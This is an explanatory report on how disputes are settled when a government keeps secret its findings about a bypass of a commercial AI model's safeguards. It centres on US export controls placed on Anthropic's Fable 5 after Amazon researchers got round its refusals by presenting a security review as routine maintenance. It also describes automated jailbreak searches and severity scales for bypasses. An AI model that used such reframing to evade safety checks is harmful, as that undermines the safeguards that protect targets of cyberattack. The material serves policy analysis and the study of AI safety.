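# Resolving disputes when a government holds secret findings about a commercial AI model's safeguards

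## What is a safeguard bypass, and how does evidence about one become secret?

A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way to get past the measures an AI developer uses to stop its model from helping with harmful tasks. Academics, security firms, criminals and government testers all look for bypasses, and no developer has yet built a model that resists every one. Usually the finder tells the developer or posts the method online. But a government that learns of a bypass may judge it a danger to national security and keep the evidence from the developer, the public or both. A developer denied the evidence has to answer a claim about its own product that it cannot examine. In June 2026, for example, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, because of a bypass. Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence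 of it.

### The layers of a hosted model's safeguards

Most leading commercial models are hosted, meaning they run on computers that the developer or its cloud partners operate, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore intervene on every request and every answer. Anthropic lists four layers of safeguards for Fable 5. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Access controls determine who gets which version; Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners. Offline monitoring searches past use for signs of abuse, which is why Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. According to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the large developers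 have converged on this kind of layering because training alone is not enough.

Which requests a classifier blocks matters a good deal in a dispute. In cybersecurity, the same request can come from an attacker or from someone defending a network, so Anthropic sorts requests into four classes. It prohibits some, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" work, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), even though professionals do this legitimately every day. The third class is "low-risk dual use", such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and here Anthropic blocks a large share of the requests it believes are harmless. The fourth is benign work like debugging, which it intends to allow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes blocking these harmless requests as a safety margin, which is larger for Fable 5 than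 for any earlier model. A block is therefore weak evidence that a request was dangerous, so bypassing one is also weak evidence that the model produced anything dangerous.

### Narrow and universal bypasses

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) uses a harmless example to show how safeguards fail. The researchers tried to stop language models from ever producing the word "purple". They wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make. Before any safety training, a small model named Vicuna avoided the word on about 11% of the test questions. After training on pairs of good and bad answers, it avoided the word on 100% of them. The researchers then ran an automated search for text that would bring the word back when added to a question. With this text added, the trained model avoided "purple"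 only 3.5% of the time. They retrained the model on examples of such text, and it then avoided the word every time when tested on new examples of the same kind. When they repeated the search against the retrained model, its success rate fell to zero.

The attackers in this experiment could see the models' inner workings, unlike outsiders attacking a hosted model, and the models were small even for their day. A filter that scanned each answer for the forbidden word, "purple", did withstand the attacks. But unlike "purple", "help with a cyberattack" has no exact definition, so a real developer can fail either by defining harm badly or by enforcing a good definition badly.

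The strings worked across the whole set of questions, so they are a small-scale example of a universal bypass. A phrasing that drew out the word only when the question was about grapes would be a narrow one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "universal" for added text that unlocks prohibited answers across many requests, potentially in unrelated fields. The best-known example dates from the early months of ChatGPT, when users could paste one passage in front of almost any forbidden question and get an answer. Anthropic is less strict about range and calls a bypass universal if it unblocks "an entire class" of harmful behaviours, which could all lie within cybersecurity. It also distinguishes minor bypasses, which reach only into the safety margin.

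Two parties can use the word "bypass" and mean different things. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that no tester had found a universal bypass of Fable 5. CNAS points out that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, had built a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Both statements can be true if the institute's bypass worked for only a limited range of tasks, but readers can't check that without the evidence.

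### How the evidence becomes secret

Formal classification is the most regulated route to secrecy. The US *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets an authorised official classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, it falls into a listed category, and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The categories include intelligence sources and methods, and "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that relate to national security, so a working bypass of a powerful model could plausibly qualify. Officials may not classify something to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, but they may classify a compilation of public facts if the whole reveals something new. A government comparison of several companies' safeguards might qualify as such a compilation.

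To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, meaning that an agency has found them eligible for access. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know". Executive Order 13526 defines that need narrowly, as a determination by the executive branch that the person requires the information to perform or assist in a lawful governmental function. Repairing a dangerous model at the government's request might count, but defending a company's product probably would not. Agencies are supposed to establish the need before they begin clearing someone. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearance to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland.

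Government tests of commercial models already produce findings of this sort. In November 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, ran a classified review of several language models. According to press reporting reproduced by the AI Incident Database, people familiar with the review said it found security concerns particular to Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and that the conclusion put off some parts of the Pentagon. In June 2026 a US official disclosed that a Mythos model from Anthropic had found weaknesses in classified government systems. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Those tests concerned what a model can do, not whether its safeguards hold, but they bear on how much damage a bypass could cause, and a full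 account of them would reveal the government's own weak points.

A finding can also be secret without being classified. A third party, perhaps a competitor or business partner of the developer, may report a bypass to officials in confidence. The report behind the Fable 5 order came from researchers at Amazon, but officials at first described the source only as a "highly credible trusted partner". Under the 2009 order, an organisation as well as an individual can be a confidential source, so a private report like this may later gain formal protection too.

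Under a nondisclosure agreement, by contrast, the developer can usually see the evidence but the public can't. For example, CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with the guardrails removed. A company has good commercial reasons to keep such work confidential. The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, likewise attaches confidentiality and nondisclosure terms to the early access that developers may volunteer.

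Sometimes a government simply does not share its evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that gave no specific details of the national security concern. This may be the worst position for a developer, because classification at least comes with written criteria, a named official and an expiry date.

Intelligence agencies can share part of a secret through a tearline, a releasable summary that gives the substance of a classified report without its sources, methods or operational details. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires the summary to stay consistent with the original report. The directive gives agencies seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one. The summary may go to recipients outside the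 federal government, but the request and appeal procedures are for intelligence agencies, so a company has to find an agency willing to ask on its behalf.

The format also suits some findings better than others. A warning that a certain group plans to attack a power station is useful even if the reader never learns who overheard the plan. But to reproduce a bypass, the developer needs the technique itself. If government testers found that technique with tools they want to protect, removing the "method" may remove everything the developer could act on.

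### Reasons for secrecy and their cost to the developer

Governments have good reason to protect a source, since companies will stop reporting one another's flaws if doing so reveals their identity. But when the source is secret, the developer cannot ask the finder which version of the model they used, how many attempts they made, or whether they had special access, and it cannot judge the finder's motives.

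Governments also want to keep attackers from learning how to perform a bypass. That strongly justifies withholding a technique from the public, but it is a weak reason to withhold it from the developer, who is best placed to fix the flaw. Anthropic accepts that secrecy can help, and its proposed severity scale gives a lower discoverability score to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Keeping the details from the public still has a drawback for the company, because it cannot show customers or independent experts that an alarming claim is minor.

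A government body can publish a finding about a bypass without publishing instructions for repeating it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. Its staff used common bypass techniques to get usable attack-planning information from all four. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) labels the products A to D, redacts some of the material and prints comments from the companies. Readers can tell that the safeguards failed on all four products, but not which product gave which answer. GAO finished the report on 16 October and made it public on 18 November.

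The remaining reason, and the one developers have most cause to fear, is that an intelligence agency may want to use the flaw, for instance against a foreign user of the model, and a repair would end that. No public evidence shows that the US government has kept a model bypass for this purpose. If an agency did, the developer would go on selling a flawed product, and anyone else who found the flaw could use it too.

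### How a model bypass differs from a software flaw

Governments and companies have decades of practice in handling secret software flaws, but their rules may not all suit AI models. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) warned that the existing system for reporting software flaws lacked precedent for flaws in machine-learning models.

The most helpful difference is speed of repair. When a software company fixes a flaw, its customers have to install the update, and many are slow to do so. The developer of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once. Central repair weakens one traditional argument for secrecy, that publicity would expose customers who have not yet updated. Within three weeks of the Fable 5 order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more of customers' harmless coding requests,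 which Anthropic concedes is a drawback.

A software patch can remove a particular bug for good, but a model's safeguards rest on a boundary learned from examples, and CNAS argues that no such boundary generalises perfectly. Its short history of attacks and defences supports this. By January 2026, Anthropic's defences had withstood some 1,700 hours of testing without a universal bypass. In February, UK AISI published an automated attack method that improves itself using only the model's visible responses, and in April it found a universal bypass of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. No developer can therefore currently prove that its model is free of bypasses.

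A bypass found on one model can also work on others. CyberScoop's September 2026 interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* covers bypasses that researchers found on small, freely downloadable models and that then worked directly on the leading commercial ones. A government that tells one developer about a bypass may therefore hold a finding that affects several, and publishing it after the first developer fixes its model could expose the others. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would send each report to every affected party.

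Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot repair or recall the copies people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can run the model privately and strip out its safeguards. The Department of Homeland Security showed members of Congress what such altered models will answer, according to a press account posted by the House Homeland Security Committee, though the department concealed the models' names. For these models, the useful response may be to protect whatever an attacker would target.

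### Four questions in a dispute

A dispute over a secret finding is easier to follow when split into four questions: does the bypass exist, how serious is it, what remedy is due, and who may order that remedy? People often confuse these questions, for example by treating proof that a bypass works as if it settled what should happen to the model. Each question requires different evidence, so secrecy makes some harder to answer than others.

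Confirming that a bypass exists requires running the technique on the right version of the model, with the ordinary safeguards switched on, and checking the output. Without the technique, a developer can only search its own records for something that resembles the claim.

The seriousness of a bypass depends mostly on capability gain, meaning what it lets an attacker do that existing tools and other available models do not. If officials share the model's output but withhold how they obtained it, the developer can still check whether weaker models produce the same thing, which can be enough to assess the gain. It is harder to judge from outside how easily others could find or repeat the bypass, and the two sides may also disagree about which severity scale to use.

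CNAS describes remedies that range from patching the single bypass, through wider changes to the safeguards and identity checks on users, to cutting off public access. A targeted patch requires the technique, or at least a good description of the behaviour to block. The less of this a government shares, the more the developer has to rely on broader remedies such as a shutdown, which can be carried out without it.

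The law determines who may order a remedy. The June 2026 order on AI security expressly creates no mandatory licence for releasing a model, and when officials acted against Fable 5 ten days later, they relied on export controls instead. A developer that hasn't seen the bypass can still dispute the choice of legal power, but it will struggle to dispute whether the facts justified using that power.

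## What happened when the US government acted on a bypass of Claude Fable 5?

The US export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June 2026. They followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and ended after Anthropic trained a new safety classifier and made several promises to the Commerce Department. The government and Anthropic agree on most of the dates but disagree about how serious the bypass was and how Anthropic responded when officials asked it to act. Most accounts of their conversations come from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome.

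### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were poor before Fable 5 came out. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute over military uses of its models. Project Glasswing had also caused friction. Through this programme, Anthropic had been giving selected organisations access to Mythos since April so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecommunications firm quickly once officials asked. Herrera and Nolan also report, citing The Washington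 Post, that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release, and so before the government heard about the bypass.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said it had told the government the date several times and that officials had not objected. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported a stronger claim from Anthropic, that it had received explicit approval. The difference matters because officials who stay silent have not approved a release. Neither article cites a document.

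Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that same week. Two sources familiar with Amazon said to Herrera and Nolan that the company promptly told Anthropic what it had found. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him. Axios reports that Amazon shared its written report with officials on Thursday night, and that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Axios does not name these companies or describe what they told officials.

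It is also unclear why Amazon ran the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Politico report in which a source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown, so it probably didn't run the tests to hurt the company.

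Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source on Anthropic's side said that in a call at 1 pm Eastern time, the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be accurate if the earlier calls dealt with the bypass and a threat to national security was first mentioned at 1 pm. According to Nolan's summary of Politico's account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued during several calls that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him directly that he was making a bad decision.

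The models were still running when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs an export licence. Anthropic needed one to give any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg News story based on a copy of the letter, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. This supports Anthropic's own description of the letter.

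The order's terms did not restrict American users. But US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Its own foreign employees would also have lost access. By about 10 pm, the company had switched off both models for all users worldwide.

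### The two accounts

David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI czar, set out the government's case on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown a bypass, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He also wrote that Anthropic had always said safety came first, but here it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

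Anthropic had said that its Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and then offered one to the public behind safeguards. If researchers could find a gap in those safeguards within days, it was reasonable to worry that the next gap might let through something worse, even if the first exposed very little. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that bypasses reaching the dangerous capabilities were "on the immediate horizon". Officials answered the charge that they had singled out one company by telling Axios that no other model on the market surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government.

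Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a single narrow bypass. It said the flaws this bypass exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The company had said at launch that some bypasses were inevitable. It had designed Fable 5's safeguards to keep them narrow or expensive, after thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private firms. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. In the GAO's covert tests that spring, common techniques worked on all four products, which suggests that Anthropic was not exaggerating.

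The accounts conflict most directly over whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Outsiders can't tell from this evidence which account is right. Anthropic more clearly declined to withdraw the model voluntarily, since it kept Fable 5 running until the letter came. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites Politico's report that Amodei resisted requests to pull it.

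The government demanded that Anthropic fix the model or withdraw it. Nobody can train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so by Friday afternoon Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down.

### What Amazon's report showed

Anthropic had more than "verbal evidence". By the evening of 12 June it had reviewed a written report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and it had shared Amazon's paper with Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. But the government had not confirmed to Anthropic that this report was the evidence, or that there was no other evidence.

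In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read the paper. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older Anthropic model, open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. The researchers then presented the work as ordinary maintenance and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

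Moussouris's account calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her to read the paper, though she also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Officials were not persuaded. One source told Axios that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat", but that label has no bearing on whether she described the paper correctly.

Jeremy Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, makes the opposing argument that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses in someone else's code. Anthropic disclosed on 30 June, but not in its first statement, that in one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This may be one of the test scripts Moussouris describes, since a script that checks a repair often has to attempt the attack. Anthropic classes the episode as routine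 defensive work that fell within its safety margin. An exploit demonstration does not quite fit that description, because the company's scheme lists exploit development as high-risk dual use.

The bypass existed in the sense that the technique got Fable 5 to answer requests it was set to refuse, and Anthropic itself came to call it "the reported bypass". Moussouris objects to the refusal itself, which she thinks should never have been there. It was harder to settle how serious the bypass was.

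Anthropic tried to answer this by giving the same tasks to other models. It found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. It then tested whether eight models could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, and all of them did. These were five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8, plus GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Since Kimi is outside the reach of US export controls, an attacker denied Fable 5 could have used Kimi to get the same result.

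Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the capability gain was small for the flaws in Amazon's report. But Anthropic ran the comparison and picked the models, and its post gives no success rates or numbers of attempts. A weaker model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries is less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. The tests also covered only the flaws in the report, so they can't show what the same technique would have gotten Fable 5 to produce on harder code, where a Mythos-class model would be expected to outperform weaker models. That possibility was closer to what officials feared.

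Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, addressed part of this gap in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that nobody could give Fable 5 all the code of Linux, a very large operating system, and get back every security flaw, and that Amazon didn't claim otherwise. He also said that only the Mythos models could turn demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

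### The experts' letter

Stamos also organised the main public protest. On Sunday 14 June he sent Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", asking them to lift the order. About 100 security professionals from companies including Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google had signed it by Monday. By Tuesday the number was nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

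The letter argued that the bypass had enabled only secure code review (SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). It called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and warned that the order took tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly.

The signatories knew a lot about how defenders use these models but very little about the evidence. Moussouris, who signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper. Their letter is therefore good evidence that the order hurt defenders, but it adds little independent evidence about the bypass. The letter's claim about Mythos also conflicts with Anthropic's. The company wrote on 30 June that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model, a statement that a worried official could have cited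 against the letter. Anthropic defended Fable 5 on the different ground that its safeguards prevented users from accessing those abilities.

### Other grounds for the order, and which were classified

Anthropic and its defenders argued almost entirely about Amazon's report, but the order may have been based on more than that report. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body, was responsible for that assessment (S&P Global (2026)).

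That answer is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic says about CAISI. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have tested the original safeguards only after the order, or its risk assessment may have dealt with the power of the underlying model rather than the safeguards around it. The public learned of the praise from Anthropic and of the evaluation from Kessler, and each had a reason to cite the part that helped their own case.

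Albergotti, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that the White House also acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear which group officials meant or how they learned of the suspected access. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the bypass and the export controls. Nolan, summarizing the same story, writes that the group used Amazon's bypass, but the updated version of Albergotti's article does not connect the group to the bypass.

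The claim rests on one anonymous source, but it would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and went only to chosen partners, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to restrict Mythos 5. The government would have had a reason if it feared that the wrong people had obtained the model. When Lutnick partly lifted the order two weeks later, his letter referred to "diversion risks", the usual export-control term for goods reaching someone other than the approved recipient. If this fear was a real motive, Anthropic spent the first days after the order rebutting a different allegation.

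Officials also had new reason to fear what Mythos could do. On 11 June, the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and cited General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as the source. But a US official later told Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested a Mythos model together under Project Glasswing, and that it had identified certain weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Capability tests like these suggest that a complete bypass could do more harm, but they don't change the fact that Amazon's bypass was narrow.

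These materials had different kinds of secrecy, which commentators often ran together.

| Material | Known readers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's report on Fable 5 | Amazon, US officials, Anthropic, Moussouris | Unpublished; no public sign that the government classified it |
| Lutnick's letter of 12 June | Anthropic, Bloomberg News | Private; no public sign of classification |
| The government's own risk evaluation | US officials | Unshared; Kessler's reported testimony leaves open whether it is classified |
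| Grounds for suspecting China-linked access | US officials, if the report is right | Unshared, and possibly classified if they came from intelligence |
| Results of the Mythos tests on government systems | Intelligence agencies and, to an unknown extent, Anthropic | Details probably classified; a senator and an official disclosed the outline |

The main document in the dispute was a private company's report that the developer already had and an outside expert could discuss on her blog, so security clearances don't explain why officials put nothing about it in writing. They may have been rushed, since Lutnick's letter came only about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent. Nobody outside government can say whether classification prevented officials from sharing the risk evaluation and the suspicion about China, or whether they chose not to.

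### How the controls ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, and officials told Axios that the staff would meet the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on safeguards that no one could bypass, a condition that no developer knows how to meet. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a shared way to judge how dangerous a future bypass was.

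The government first eased its restrictions on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model.

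On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The technical part of the settlement was the new safety classifier. Anthropic says it blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique in Amazon's report, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still respond, but with too little detail to help an attacker. CyberScoop reports that 99.9% of attempts are blocked, but Anthropic's own figure is safer to rely on. Both figures cover only the technique Amazon reported, and a determined attacker would try variations.

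Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was right that it would weaken the model, but wrong that nobody could fix the behaviour, if blocking one technique counts as a fix. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. The user may therefore get much the same answer from the weaker model, unless it refuses. The classifier is mainly useful if Fable 5 would do better than Opus 4.8 on harder targets.

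Whether the shutdown was proportionate depends on how much weight one gives to that possibility. On the published evidence, a worldwide shutdown was far more than Amazon's findings called for. Anthropic had the report from the start and could have kept Fable 5 online under closer monitoring while it worked on a classifier. A government that expected a much worse bypass within days might still have wanted the model offline until the fix was ready, but officials have published nothing to support such a forecast.

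The settlement also did not decide who may order such a remedy. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Legal experts disagreed about whether export controls could apply to a hosted model. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Kessler told the House committee in July that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the formally voluntary path laid out in the June executive order.

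## How can two sides agree on how serious a bypass is?

When Anthropic and the US government argued about Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no common scale for rating a bypass. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A shared scale can help two sides identify the fact they disagree about, though it can't show what a secret bypass does. In the Fable 5 dispute, they mostly disagreed about how much attackers could already do without Fable 5.

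### How the scale works

An assessor scores each bypass on four axes, starting with capability gain, which is how much the bypass adds beyond existing tools such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. A bypass gets the top score of 4 if misuse would have severe consequences and it either produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts. Unreliable output lowers the score because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

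If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding gets the lowest level, CJS-0 or "Informational". Otherwise the assessor scores three more axes:

- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization depends on the skill and effort an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high.
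- Discoverability depends on how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

The assessor adds up the scores, and the total sets the level, from CJS-1 (low) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, which makes the scale roughly logarithmic. Adding scores on a logarithmic scale amounts to multiplying the quantities they represent. This suits risk, because a bypass that does twice the damage and is three times as easy to use is about six times as bad. But a sum can be high even when one of the numbers in it is zero, whereas a product would be zero, so without the stopping rule a famous and easy bypass that gave attackers nothing new could still get a high total.

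Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A standard example of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form, gets CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

Assessors may raise the computed level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three sample reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough, no fix is possible in the near term, or the bypass is worse when combined with others that remain open. A developer therefore cannot argue the level down once it is computed, but can still dispute the scores behind it. The draft does not name anyone to settle such disputes or make clear whether an assessor may raise a finding that stopped at zero.

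### The CNAS axes

CNAS had proposed four axes of its own on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is how widely the bypass works, from a single prompt, to many prompts in one field, to many prompts across several fields. Depth is whether it keeps working for one exchange, a whole conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, and the lowest end includes capabilities already available elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. CNAS wrote these axes for government assessors and gave no numbers or formula for combining them.

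The two schemes would rank some findings differently. A technique that worked for every kind of cyberattack but nothing else would score very high on Anthropic's breadth axis and only mid-range on CNAS's universality axis.

Anthropic's CJS scale has no direct equivalent of depth. When UK AISI extended its bypass of Fable 5 from single exchanges to longer tasks, the finding became more serious by CNAS's definition. To rate it as more serious on the CJS scale, an assessor would have to show that the extension gave attackers a greater capability gain or saved them effort. CNAS's approach seems better here, because a real intrusion takes many steps and a bypass that fails after one reply leaves the attacker to do the rest.

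Anthropic's stopping rule produces the largest difference. Suppose a phrase spreads online that gets a model to answer hundreds of forbidden questions, all with material from textbooks. The finding is CJS-0 under Anthropic's rule. CNAS would record a low score for unlocks and high scores for universality and diffusion. An official could reasonably worry about what the phrase would unlock in the developer's next model.

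### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of business programs. It imagines someone bypassing a model's safeguards in December 2021, when the flaw became public, and getting the model to find it when no other tool could. The capability gain would be large, so the assessor would go on to the other axes. A technique that found only this flaw would score zero for breadth. The assessor could still raise the final level, because Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as one sample reason for doing so.

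Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a bypass that gets a current model to find it gives attackers no new capability, and the scoring stops at CJS-0. The model's output is the same as it would have been before scanners could detect the flaw. Only the baseline, meaning what attackers can do without the bypass, has changed.

Log4Shell is an easy example because everyone can agree on the date it became public. Amazon's tests of Fable 5 were harder to judge because the researchers had planted flaws in new code, and no database of known flaws would list them. Someone had to try other tools and models on the same code to find out whether attackers could have found the flaws without Fable 5.

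### The Fable 5 bypass, scored twice

The government has never published a score for Amazon's bypass, and Anthropic has called it "minor" without publishing a CJS level. The table uses each side's public statements to estimate how that side would rate the bypass on the four axes.

| Axis | Anthropic's account | The officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None: every model Anthropic tested wrote the same exploit demonstration | Substantial: the bypass helped make a cyber weapon work, and worse bypasses were close |
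| Breadth | Low: the technique reached one borderline behaviour | Higher: it worked on several flaws and might work on other code |
| Ease of weaponization | Low: the researchers needed several manual steps | Higher, if the output was close to a usable weapon |
| Discoverability | Low: Amazon reported it in confidence | High: Amazon found it within days of the release |

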